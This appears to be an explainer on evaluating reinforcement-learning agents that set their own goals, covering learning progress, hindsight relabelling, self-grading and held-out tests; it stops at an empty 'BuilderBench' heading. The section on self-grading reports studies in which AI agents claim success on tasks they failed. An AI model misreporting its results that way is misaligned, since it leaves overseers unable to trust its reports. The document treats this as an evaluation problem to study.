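# How to evaluate reinforcement-learning agents that set their own goals

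## What is an agent that sets its own goals, and how is it trained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An engineer usually defines the reward, such as points in a video game or a signal that a robot has put a part in the right place. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal) generates, selects and pursues its own goals, and computes its own reward for reaching them. Researchers build such agents because they want machines that, like infants, acquire many skills without being given a list of tasks. Judging whether such an agent has learned well requires knowing what it learns and from what signal.

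### Reinforcement learning in a few terms

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simulated robot arm that faces two cubes on a table. The *state* at each moment is the positions and speeds of the gripper and the cubes. The agent picks an *action*, here four numbers that set where the gripper moves next and how far it opens. The state then changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and an *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to the reset. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

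Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, written $\{S, A, T, \rho_0, R\}$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $R$ is the reward function. To get cube 1 into the left corner, an engineer would write an $R$ that returns 0 when the cube is there and −1 otherwise. A policy that succeeds at this task puts cube 1 in the left corner but can't be used to put it in the right corner.

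### Goals, and a policy that takes them as input

An agent that pursues more than a single fixed task needs an explicit notion of a goal. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The goal embedding $z_g$ is a compact description of what the agent is to reach, and the goal-achievement function $R_g$ measures how well the agent has achieved it. For the goal "cube 1 at this spot on the table", $z_g$ holds the spot's two coordinates, and $R_g$ checks whether the cube lies within some small distance of the spot. Both parts are necessary because the coordinates don't specify how close the cube must be, and the policy needs a compact description of the goal as input, which the scoring function doesn't provide.

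The arm in *CURIOUS* has four families of goals, called modules: reach a point with the gripper, push cube 1 to a point on the table, pick up cube 1 and place it at a point in space, and stack cube 1 on cube 2. Other agents take goals as images or as sentences. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal more broadly, as any function that scores a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an attempt. This definition includes goals such as "move as fast as possible while keeping this pattern of leg movements" and "jump twice", the second of which nobody could check from a single state.

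A goal-conditioned policy is a rule $\Pi: S \times Z_G \to A$ for choosing actions based on the current state and goal, where $Z_G$ is the space of goal embeddings. If the table is the same but the target is different, the policy moves the arm differently. *CURIOUS* uses a single neural network for all four goal families, with an extra input that indicates the current family. An agent's goal space is the set of goals it can represent, and its skill repertoire is the goal space together with the policy learned for it.

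### A problem with the reward taken out

None of this makes an agent autotelic yet. In ordinary multi-goal learning, the engineer replaces the single reward function $R$ with a set of reward functions, one per goal, and gives the agent a goal at the start of each episode. In their survey, Colas and colleagues go further and remove the rewards from the model altogether. This leaves $\{S, A, T, \rho_0\}$, a reward-free Markov decision process, which describes the arm, the cubes and how they move, but does not rank one arrangement of cubes above another.

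The agent then has to supply four things that the engineer used to: a way of encoding goals, a way to tell which encodings are valid goals, a rule for choosing among them, and a function that scores its attempts. Few agents learn all four. The arm in *CURIOUS* chooses what to practise, but its designers wrote the four families of goals and the tests for success. The survey still counts it as autotelic, a term it applies to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals.

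Whether an agent counts as autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, depends partly on where one draws the line around the agent. The game-playing program Agent57 picks, before each episode, how much weight to give to the game's score and how much to a bonus for exploring. Its developers never speak of goals, but the survey treats the weight as a goal embedding and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic. Two systems that share the label may therefore differ a good deal in how much they worked out for themselves.

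### One training cycle

At the start of an episode, the cubes lie at random positions and the agent observes the state. It then samples a goal by first sampling a goal family and then drawing a random target from that family's space. For example, it might draw "push", with a target 30 centimetres to the right of cube 1.

The policy then takes the state and the goal as input and outputs a movement, repeating this until the episode ends. Suppose the gripper clips the edge of the cube, which slides off at an angle and stops well short of the target. The agent stores each step in memory as a record of state, action and next state. Under the original goal, it receives a reward of −1 at every step, the same as if it had never touched the cube.

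Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from such episodes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm keeps the original record of the episode and also replays it with a goal that the agent did reach. For the arm, the new goal is the spot where the cube stopped, so the replayed episode counts as a successful push.

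Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which movements the agent chooses but not how cubes slide. It requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Relabelling helps most where success is rare. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per action until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts with no skill will practically never hit the target, and more varied exploration does not help because the space is too large. With relabelling, at least half of the replayed episodes contain a reward other than −1, so the agent always has something to learn from.

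In *CURIOUS*, the agent replaces the goal with a later outcome of the same episode in 80 percent of the records it trains on. It also uses episodes from one family of goals to train on another. For example, when the agent tries to push a cube, its gripper passes through a series of points, and each point can serve as a goal for learning to reach. To train on goals about a cube, the agent uses episodes in which that cube moved.

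The agent then computes an internal reward for each relabelled record, using its own scoring function and no outside signal. The reward is 0 if the step satisfies the substitute goal and −1 if it does not. A standard learning algorithm then updates the policy, using a second network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to.

The last step updates the goal sampler. In one episode out of ten, the arm tests itself on a random goal family without the random noise it otherwise adds to its movements. It adds the result, pass or fail, to a running record of how well it does on that family. More complex agents also revise their goal encodings and scoring function at this step, so the standard of success can change along with the agent's skill.

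### Why agents practise where they are improving

A goal space may hold far more goals than an agent can master in its lifetime. Some are trivial and some impossible. Many of these agents therefore choose goals by learning progress, the change in competence over a period of practice. Competence on a family of goals $i$, written $C_i$, is the probability of success, and learning progress is its rate of change:

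$$LP_i = \frac{dC_i}{dt}$$

The agent cannot observe that probability, so it estimates it from its self-tests. In *CURIOUS*, $C_i(n)$ is the share of successes in the last $l$ tests out of $n$, and the estimate of progress compares that share with the one before it:

$$LP_i \approx C_i(n) - C_i(n-l)$$

The agent then picks family $i$ out of $N$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

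where $\varepsilon$ is a small share of purely random choice.

In an invented example with $l = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the arm reached its target in ten tests out of ten, both before and now, so progress on reaching is 0. Pushing went from three successes to seven (progress of 0.4), picking up and placing went from one to two (0.1), and stacking stayed at zero (0). The agent will then choose pushing with probability 0.69, picking up and placing with 0.21, and reaching and stacking with 0.05 each. It rarely chooses what it has mastered or what it cannot yet begin to do, but the random share ensures that it still tries both from time to time. Once pushing levels off, the agent chooses it less often. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change in competence, the agent will also practice reaching more often if it starts to forget how to reach.

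Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that a simpler rule, practising goals of middling difficulty, would keep favouring a goal that succeeds half the time by pure chance, though there is nothing to learn. The true learning progress on such a goal is zero, but the estimated progress often isn't. The success rates of two batches of ten coin flips differ by about 0.18 on average, which would exceed the real progress on picking up and placing in the example above. Longer test windows reduce this error but make the agent react later. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) also note in *MAGELLAN* that past progress is only a stand-in for the improvement that practice has yet to bring.

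### Predicting and controlling

Learning progress originally measured improvement in prediction rather than competence. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), a robot on a baby's play mat learns to predict the effects of its actions, and its reward is the decrease in its prediction errors. Earlier designs rewarded the errors themselves, on the theory that surprise marks something new. A robot rewarded this way might keep running into a wall because it can never quite predict the bounce. Rewarding the decrease in error removes the incentive to seek out noise, since errors in predicting noise do not decrease.

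Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, set the two kinds of motive side by side. In a knowledge-based motive, interest depends on how well the agent predicts. If $E$ is its average prediction error in a set of similar situations, the reward is

$$r = E(t-\theta) - E(t)$$

where $\theta$ is the time between the two measurements. The restriction to similar situations matters. A robot that turned from a leaf in the wind to a blank wall would otherwise earn a large reward for having learned nothing. A competence-based motive has nearly the same formula, but $E$ is replaced by the distance between the goal the agent set and the result it got.

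An agent can predict well without being able to control what it predicts, and vice versa. A robot arm may predict perfectly that a cube beyond its reach will stay where it is, but be unable to move it. It may also learn to push a cube to any spot without ever forming an explicit prediction. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives a practical reason to prefer control: a robot that explores its own movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. Autotelic agents have competence-based motives. An agent with only a knowledge-based motive may explore widely, but it represents no goals, so an evaluator cannot give it one to reach.

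An internal motive is not always intrinsic. A child who does homework to get a good job years later has an internal motive, since nobody is forcing them to work, but the work still serves a separate end. Oudeyer and Kaplan would call the motive intrinsic only if the child enjoyed the problems.

### From robots to language models

Baranes and Oudeyer's robots, including a four-legged walker and an arm with a fishing rod, chose targets by competence progress. Forestier and colleagues put a humanoid torso in front of two joysticks, one of which steered a second robot that could push a ball. Their agents kept a library of past movements and reused the one whose outcome was closest to the new goal. *CURIOUS* replaced the library with a single neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning.

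In all these systems, people had fixed the kinds of goal in advance. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to define goals for an agent in a text-based kitchen. After each episode, the model reads the transcript and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, which is hindsight relabelling in plain English. It also proposes new goals by combining two to four that the agent has already reached, and its judgement of success serves as the scoring function. The goal space therefore includes roughly anything that can be put in a sentence.

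Work from 2025 addresses separate parts of the cycle. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025), one language model explores and then writes instructions that its behaviour would have fulfilled, and a second model trains on the pairs of instructions and behaviour. *HERAKLES* (2025) takes goals and their reward functions as given and uses each mastered goal as a building block for harder ones. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) proposes a task whenever the user gives none, and keeps files from one run to the next. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a similar agent. When it has no tasks pending, it inspects a catalogue of its skills, scores candidate tasks partly by how few skills it has in each category, and must spread its list of tasks over at least four categories.

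*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the least constrained setup so far. It gave the coding assistant Claude Code a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left thirteen copies there for thirty hours each. The first prompt was "Begin", and an automatic prompt to continue followed whenever the agent stopped. No prompt named a task or a reward, though in the main runs a file described the agent as curious and easily bored. One copy spelled its name in cubes and later set up ten blocks as bowling pins. Every hour the island and the agent's working context reset and only its files remained, so it had to write down anything it would need to remember. Nothing in this setup computes learning progress, and there is no $R_g$ for an experimenter to inspect. The agent states its goal in English and judges, also in English, whether it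 has reached it.

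## Why does a success rate on fixed tasks fail to measure such an agent?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer who writes the reward can also write the test. If the task is to put cube 1 in the left corner, the engineer runs the trained policy a hundred times and counts how often the cube ends up there. Benchmarks for language-model agents apply the same method to a longer list of tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula. For $N$ tasks, a checking program returns $s_i = 1$ if the agent completed task $i$ and $s_i = 0$ if it did not, and

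$$\text{SuccessRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A success rate on fixed tasks is a good measure when an agent is trained and tested on the same goals. In their survey, Colas and colleagues call the evaluation of ordinary agents "often trivial", because the experimenter wrote the reward functions and knows in advance what the agent can do in its world. Testing generalization is also simple, because the experimenter can hold out some goals of the same kind and test the agent on them after training.

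Nobody knows beforehand which skills an autotelic agent will acquire. An evaluator can still test it on a fixed list of tasks, or count how often it reaches the goals it sets itself. But either success rate may stay flat or even fall as the agent becomes more capable.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Colas and colleagues faced this problem with LMA3, their agent that uses a language model to define goals in a text-based kitchen. They had no objective set of test goals, so they made one by hand. They applied each type of action to each suitable object ("slice the red apple", "open the fridge") and added the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, which gave 69 goals. They also trained a baseline agent on these 69 goals, with a hand-written function to recognize each one. The baseline scored 1.00 at the end of training, and LMA3, which had no prior knowledge of the list, scored 0.98.

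The two agents score nearly the same on the list, with the baseline slightly ahead. But in 10,000 episodes LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct descriptions of things it had done, such as putting a yellow ingredient in the cupboard. Some of these descriptions reword others, and some are wrong, since a language model wrote and checked them. Even so, the baseline could represent only 69 goals, and a success rate on the list does not measure that difference.

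A list also saturates, because once an agent completes everything on it, further learning leaves the score unchanged. Colas and colleagues tested three reduced versions of LMA3, and all scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The version whose prompts contained neither step-by-step reasoning nor human advice scored lowest. It found a far narrower range of goals than the others, but its score was only two or three percentage points lower. The hardest item on the list was the recipe, which involves fetching herbs, finding a knife, slicing, preparing the meal and eating it. Only two of the five runs of the full LMA3 managed it. Because all 69 goals count equally, the recipe adds 1.4 percentage points to the score, the same as opening the fridge.

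The 0.98 also depends on how the experimenters tested the agent. During training LMA3 scored lower on the list, partly because it had carried out the right actions without storing them under the right description, so the lower score measured its labelling as well as its ability. Colas and colleagues got the higher figure without giving the agent more practice, by searching its memory with the baseline's hand-written recognizer.

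A list of tasks also can't show whether an agent finds anything to do without instructions. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) placed robot systems in open-ended scenarios. Policies that controlled the robot without a separate planner spent most of their time idle or moving at random, and made progress mainly when they happened to start near something relevant. Complete systems with a planner often came up with suitable tasks but then got stuck retrying one of them. A test with given instructions would have measured only execution, because the instructions would have supplied the goals.

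### Success on goals of the agent's own choosing

If the agent sets the goals instead, its success rate depends on how difficult the goals it chooses are. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built on a small language model, solved its own tasks "very well". These tasks included writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, which are all common exercises in such models' training data. When the agent did not record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again, and a success rate would count each repetition as a new success. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) guards against such loops by counting how many distinct types of action an agent performs, alongside its main score.

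An agent that keeps its goals difficult can improve without raising its success rate on them. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach positions in a maze. A neural network proposed goals that the robot could reach between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and moved on to harder ones as the robot improved. The success rate on newly proposed goals therefore tends to stay within that range, whether the robot can reach a small corner of the maze or nearly all of it, and mostly reflects the two thresholds the designers chose. Agents that choose goals by learning progress behave similarly, because they move on from a goal soon after mastering it.

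### When the agent grades itself

An autotelic agent computes its own reward, so any error in its goal-achievement function also enters its success rate. Colas and colleagues checked LMA3's language-model grader against human labels on 100 episodes, 56 successes and 44 failures. The grader rejected 9 percent of the successes (about five episodes) and accepted 9 percent of the failures (about four), so it would count about 55 successes instead of 56.

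The total comes out nearly right only because about half the attempts had succeeded. If the true success rate is $p$, the grader accepts a share $a$ of failures and rejects a share $b$ of successes, then the measured rate is

$$m = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

With $a = b = 0.09$, an agent that never succeeds would score 9 percent. A true success rate of 10 percent would be measured as about 17 percent, and a true rate of 90 percent as about 83 percent. The error raises the score on goals the agent rarely reaches and lowers it on goals it has mastered.

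An evaluator who knew $a$ and $b$ could solve for $p$, but these error rates can change as the goals get harder. In R-Zero, a training method, one language model poses questions and another learns to answer them, using an answer key that the system itself produces. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of this key fell from 79 to 63 percent as the questioner grew stronger. In VisPlay, a related method for questions about images, the key's accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds.

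Some of the questions have no proper answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and found that a growing share was invalid. R-Zero keeps a question only if agreement among the solver's answers is between 0.3 and 0.8. This filter raised the invalid share further, probably because badly posed questions produce disagreement just as hard ones do. The researchers then trained a model on each of two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and one in which a stronger model had repaired them. The comparison indicated that the invalid questions contributed to the solver's decline.

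Training can also make a grading error permanent. LMA3 stores the sequence of actions that its grader accepted for a goal and replaces it only when it finds a shorter one. An attempt that skips a necessary step is shorter than one that achieves the goal, so a single grading error can replace a correct solution with an incorrect one.

Agents that report results in words often claim to have succeeded when they failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of the software they were operating, on tasks the agents had not set themselves. In airline and retail customer service, the agents claimed success in 45 and 47 percent of their failures. The figure was 3 percent in telephone support, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani notes that establishing the cause would take more settings of this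 kind. Coding agents that filed an explicit verdict on their own work reported success in 75.8 percent of their failures. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they reported success every time they finished.

Having the agent check its own work helps less than one might expect. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to verify their complete solutions more than 99 percent of the time. When a check flagged an error, it was right about 93 percent of the time, but many wrong solutions passed. An agent's report of failure is therefore more reliable than its report of success.

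The severity of the problem depends on whether the agent's work itself shows success. In a small pilot reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), simulated users, hidden from the agent, measured the effect of each change it made. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56 percent of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A separate model that read all of the agent's work did not close the gap between claimed and measured improvement. On a different task, where the work itself showed whether it met the specification, that model's false acceptances fell to zero. This suggests that self-graded success is most credible for goals like "cube 1 at this spot", which a simple test on the state can check, and much less credible for goals like "make the island more interesting".

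### Competence depends on which goals count

These difficulties become easier to compare once competence is written as a formula. Let $P_\Pi(g)$ be the probability that policy $\Pi$ reaches goal $g$ within a set number of steps. Competence over many goals is then

$$J(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}\left[P_\Pi(g)\right]$$

where $p$ now stands for a probability distribution over goals, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over goals drawn from it. A success rate on a fixed list estimates $J$ for a $p$ that gives equal weight to the listed goals and none to any other. The agent's success rate on its own goals uses whatever $p$ its goal sampler happens to follow, so two agents sit different exams.

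The evaluator is not given the right goal distribution $p$. Florensa and colleagues assume that all goals are equally likely "for simplicity", and add that any other distribution could be used. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective for agents that modify themselves as the total utility over a sequence of tasks, where both the utility and the tasks are given. An agent that invents its own tasks produces that sequence itself, so the sequence also needs to be evaluated.

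Weighting all goals equally requires knowing which goals are valid, since a target inside the wall of a maze, for example, is not a valid goal. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2022), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, measure average success over all valid goals. They can compute this average only because they have the map, while their agent has to estimate which goals are valid from the places it has already reached.

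Even when every goal in a world can be listed, weighting them equally can mean several things. Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text world called Little-Zoo, where an agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Of the goals, 80 percent were impossible with the objects at hand, 16 percent involved grasping something, 3.2 percent growing plants, 0.7 percent growing herbivores and 0.1 percent growing carnivores. The competence of an agent that grasps perfectly and can do nothing else could correctly be reported as 16 percent over all goals, 80 percent over the possible ones, or 25 percent if the four possible categories count equally. If the agent then learned to grow carnivores, it would gain 0.1 percentage points on the first measure and 25 on the last. Gaven and colleagues state their objective as an average over uniformly drawn goals but plot training as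 an average over categories, which makes progress on the rare goals visible.

Goals in plain language add a further complication because different sentences, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple", can describe the same behaviour. Sampling sentences uniformly therefore favours the behaviours that can be phrased in the most ways.

### A worked example

Suppose a world contains exactly 100 achievable goals. Agent A sets itself 10 of them and masters 9, while agent B sets itself 80 and masters 48. Neither can reach a goal it never set. If a benchmark happens to consist of the 10 goals that A chose, and B has mastered 5 of them, A scores 90% and B scores 50%, although B has mastered more goals overall.

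| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the goals the agent set itself | 9/10 (90%) | 48/80 (60%) |
| Success on the ten-task benchmark | 9/10 (90%) | 5/10 (50%) |
| Success over all 100 goals | 9/100 (9%) | 48/100 (48%) |

A wins on both measures an evaluator could realistically compute, although B can do more than five times as much. The last row can be computed only in a toy world where somebody has counted the goals. Even a ten-goal benchmark would favor B on average if its goals were drawn at random from the full hundred, with about one success for A and five for B. But drawing them that way requires the full list.

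The ranking over all goals also depends on the choice of $p$. Let $w$ be the total weight on A's ten goals, with the rest spread evenly over the other 90. A's competence is $0.9w$. B has mastered 43 of the other 90 goals, so its competence is $0.5w + \frac{43}{90}(1-w)$. The two are equal when $w$ is about 0.54, so someone who needs those ten skills more than about 54% of the time should prefer A.

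### The case for fixed tasks

Fixed tasks let two laboratories compare agents that represent goals in different ways, such as images and sentences. They are also cheap. A few lines of code can check whether an apple is sliced, while the LMA3 experiments needed about 550,000 calls to a language model to propose, describe and score goals, which cost roughly $4,400. The results are hard to dispute because the code checks the final state of the world, not what the agent wrote about it. Advani could identify the false claims of success only because the tasks came with such checks.

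A low score is often more informative than a high one. Colas and colleagues describe their 69 goals as a test of a "minimal requirement". An agent that could not slice an apple after 10,000 episodes in a kitchen would have failed at something basic, whatever else it had learned. If the agent has a known job, the job determines $p$ and a well-made list of tasks is the right test, at least until developers have tuned their agents to it. *AI Agent Systems* keeps task success as its primary measure but treats a single headline figure as insufficient.

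### Five kinds of proxy

For agents without a known job, Colas and colleagues propose in their survey to measure competence through proxies, quantities that can be measured when competence itself can't. They compare the problem to judging generative models, such as image generators or language models trained on raw text, which also learn without a particular task. No answer key shows which of two models produced the better pictures, so researchers ask people to judge the output, or test how well a language model does on later tasks. The survey lists five kinds of proxy for autotelic agents. Exploration measures record how widely the agent has ranged, for example by coverage, the share of places or outcomes it has reached at least once. Generalization measures record its success on held-out goals, which the experimenter chose and kept it from practising. Transfer measures test whether self-directed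 learning helps the agent with a downstream task that the experimenter sets afterwards. Researchers can also examine the agent's goal representations and the order in which it learned. Robustness tests place the agent in worlds with distractors it cannot control, or with conditions that change during learning. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes measures of exploration, generalization and robustness. Colas and colleagues would ultimately like people to set goals for a trained agent and look for what it is good at, but they hold that comparing methods also requires more objective measures.

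## What does success on held-out goals show?

A held-out goal is one that the experimenter kept the agent from practising. An agent that reliably reaches such a goal must be reusing what it learned while pursuing other goals, which researchers call generalization. The usual score is the average success rate over all the held-out goals, with several attempts at each. Every agent in a comparison faces the same test goals, whatever goals it set itself during training.

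### Keeping a goal out of training

An autotelic agent picks its own goals, and hindsight relabelling lets it learn from goals it reached by accident, so the experimenter can't keep a goal out of training simply by never assigning it. One option is to withhold the goal's description. An agent that learns its goals from sentences will then never hear "grasp red tree" in training, but it may well grasp a red tree while pursuing "grasp any red thing", so only the sentence is sure to be new at test time. Another option is to choose goals so intricate that the agent will almost certainly not reach them by accident, such as a leaning tower of seven blocks. The behaviour is then very likely new as well, although the agent could still have practised it.

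What a success shows depends on what is new about the goal. The least novel goals combine familiar parts in a new way, as when an agent that knows "red" and "tree" first hears "red tree". A goal may also involve an object or property that the agent has never dealt with, so that it has to guess how the new thing behaves. Goals outside the agent's own goal space are the hardest to test. The arm in *CURIOUS* can represent "cube 1 on cube 2", but its policy has no input for requesting "cube 2 on cube 1". A score of zero on that goal would reflect the missing input, and the arm might still be able to make the movements.

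### IMAGINE and its 64 test goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues built an agent called IMAGINE that learns its goals from language (*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, 2020). It acts in Playground, a two-dimensional square where it can move, grasp objects and make some of them grow. Each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Every object is red, blue or green. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. A small grammar with the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" yields 256 achievable goals, from "go bottom left" to "grow green animal".

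The agent receives no external reward and starts with no known goals. A program acting as a parent supplies the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal and, after each episode, describes what the agent achieved. Its descriptions cover 192 of the 256 goals and never include the other 64. The agent uses these descriptions to learn a goal-achievement function and a goal-conditioned policy.

The 64 test goals fall into five types, which differ a good deal in number and difficulty:

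| What is new | Example | Test goals | Success without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour and an object never named together | "grasp red tree" | 4 | High |
| A word never heard | "grasp any flower" | 8 | Very low |
| "Grasp" with the category "animal" | "grasp any animal" | 4 | High |
| "Grasp" with one particular animal, the fly | "grasp blue fly" | 4 | High |
| "Grow" with plants | "grow any cactus" | 44 | Half at best |

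The agent achieved the training goals 95 percent of the time in scenes it had not seen before. It achieved the test goals 51 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Most of the shortfall comes from the goals in the last row of the table. The agent had learned to grow animals, so it brought plants food as often as water, but only water made them grow. An agent that always achieved the twelve easy goals, grew plants half the time and failed on every flower would score (12 + 22 + 0)/64, or 53 percent, close to the actual result.

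Colas and colleagues then let the agent invent goals. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". It sets this as a goal and scores its own attempts with a goal-achievement function, which had learned from episodes with animals to recognize growth. The function generalized well enough to reward the agent when a plant grew, so the agent gradually stopped bringing food to plants. Success on the test goals rose from 51 to 76 percent. Nearly all of the gain must come from growing plants, because the easy types had little room to improve and the agent could not invent goals with "flower", a word it did not know.

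By the strict definition, though, most of these goals were no longer held out, because the agent could invent 56 of the 64 and practise them. The 51 percent measures generalization, while the 76 percent also measures how well the agent teaches itself. Colas and colleagues partly separated the two by blocking a random half of the sentences the agent would have invented, then comparing its success on plant-growing goals it had imagined with its success on similar goals it had not. Success rates on the two groups did not differ significantly, and both were well above the rate without imagination. Ten runs can't prove that the groups are equal, but practice on some plants clearly helped with others.

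The quality of the invented goals also mattered. Of the 136 new sentences the agent could form, the other 80 were impossible ("grow red lamp") or meaningless ("go bottom top"). When Colas and colleagues added a random string of words for each of these, the agent no longer did significantly better than one without imagination.

The design of the network made an even larger difference. The main version of IMAGINE applies the same small network to each object in turn, so what it learns about one object carries over to the next. A version whose policy processed the whole scene at once scored 17 percent on the test goals without imagination and 15 percent with it. Two agents that choose goals in the same way can therefore differ threefold in their held-out scores, because the score depends on the whole system. This version also scored only about 40 percent on the training goals, so its low test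 score isn't purely a failure to generalize. Reporting both training and test scores lets a reader distinguish an agent that can't transfer its skills from one that learned few skills in the first place.

### Counting interesting interactions

Success rates say little about what an agent gets up to when it fails, so Colas and colleagues also counted what they call interesting interactions, meaning behaviour that a human observer would take for purposeful. For a set $\mathcal{I}$ of such interactions, the count over the last 600 episodes is

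$$I2C_{\mathcal{I}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{t=1}^{600}\delta_{i,t}$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is 1 if interaction $i$ occurred at the end of episode $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agent need not have intended it. Colas and colleagues computed the count for three sets: the training goals, the test goals, and an extra set in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to other supplies. Watering a sofa achieves nothing, but it is a sensible thing to try for an agent that has seen animals grow.

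Agents that imagined goals had higher counts on the test and extra sets, and about the same count on the training set. Adding random sentences significantly raised the count on the test set but not the success rate, so the count can't stand in for success. An idealized variant that imagined exactly the 64 test goals had the highest count on the test set but no increase on the extra set, because its goals gave it no reason to try things like watering a sofa. The count thus measures how inclined an agent is to try the particular things the experimenter included in the set.

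### The REAL competitions

The researchers who built IMAGINE also wrote its test, whereas in the REAL competitions (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) the organizers set the test and other teams supplied the agents. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes the first edition, which ran for six months and had 75 subscribers and 6 finalists. In an "intrinsic phase", a simulated robot arm interacts with objects on a table without rewards, tasks or guidance. In the "extrinsic phase", it then has to reach previously unknown goals. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) likens the two phases to childhood and adulthood.

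Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, set out the rules of a later version in detail. The free phase lasts 15 million time steps, or about 21 hours of simulated time, and nobody puts the objects back after the robot has knocked them about. The test consists of 50 goals. For each one, the robot sees an image of up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle) arranged on the table or on a shelf. The simulator then moves the objects, and the robot has 50 seconds to restore the arrangement. The score for a goal with $n$ objects is

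$$M_g = \sum_{o=1}^{n} e^{-c\,\lVert p^*_o - p_o\rVert}$$

where $p^*_o$ is the target position of object $o$, $p_o$ is where it ends up, and $c$ is a constant that makes an error of 10 cm worth 0.25. An object exactly in place earns 1, an object 5 cm off earns 0.5, and one 20 cm off earns about 0.06. The final score is the average of $M_g$ over the 50 goals.

Partial credit of this kind distinguishes between agents that would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test, but it also gives points when an object happens to start near its target. According to AIcrowd's *Round 1 completed*, a notice from the platform that hosted the 2019 competition, the top score in the first round was 0.235, and it came from controllers that kept the robot still. Random movement scored about 0.100 because it tended to push objects away from their targets. One team's system had learned something and scored 0.134,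 which was better than random movement but worse than staying still. The best score in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, a list of later entries, is also 0.235.

The next edition tightened the procedure. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to REAL Robots 2020*, entrants ran the free phase on their own computers and submitted the trained controller, but the ten best systems had to enter the final without any prior learning. This kept finalists from benefiting from training at home on goals that resembled the test. The second round also withdrew two aids allowed in the first, a ready-made pushing movement and direct information about the object's position, according to AIcrowd's *Round 2 starts on November 16th*.

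Cartoni and colleagues built their own systems for the benchmark and tested them mostly with one object, for which the maximum score is 1. With camera images and the ready-made push, their best system scored 0.234, against 0.021 for random actions. When it had to control the joints directly, it scored 0.149 against 0.038. The 0.234 is close to the 0.235 of 2019 only by coincidence, since random actions scored so differently in the two versions that the scales can't be the same. The push worked only along the table top, which put half the goals out of reach. If those goals scored nothing, the system averaged about 0.47 on the rest, which is the score for an object 5 or 6 cm from its target. Cartoni and colleagues didn't compare their systems with standing still, which the first competition had shown can be a harder baseline to beat than random actions.

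None of these systems chose goals during the free phase. They tried random movements, or movements that a neural network predicted would change something, stored the results, and used them to plan when given a test goal. A two-phase test allows any method of learning, so a good score does not show that an agent set its own goals or that doing so helped.

### BuilderBench

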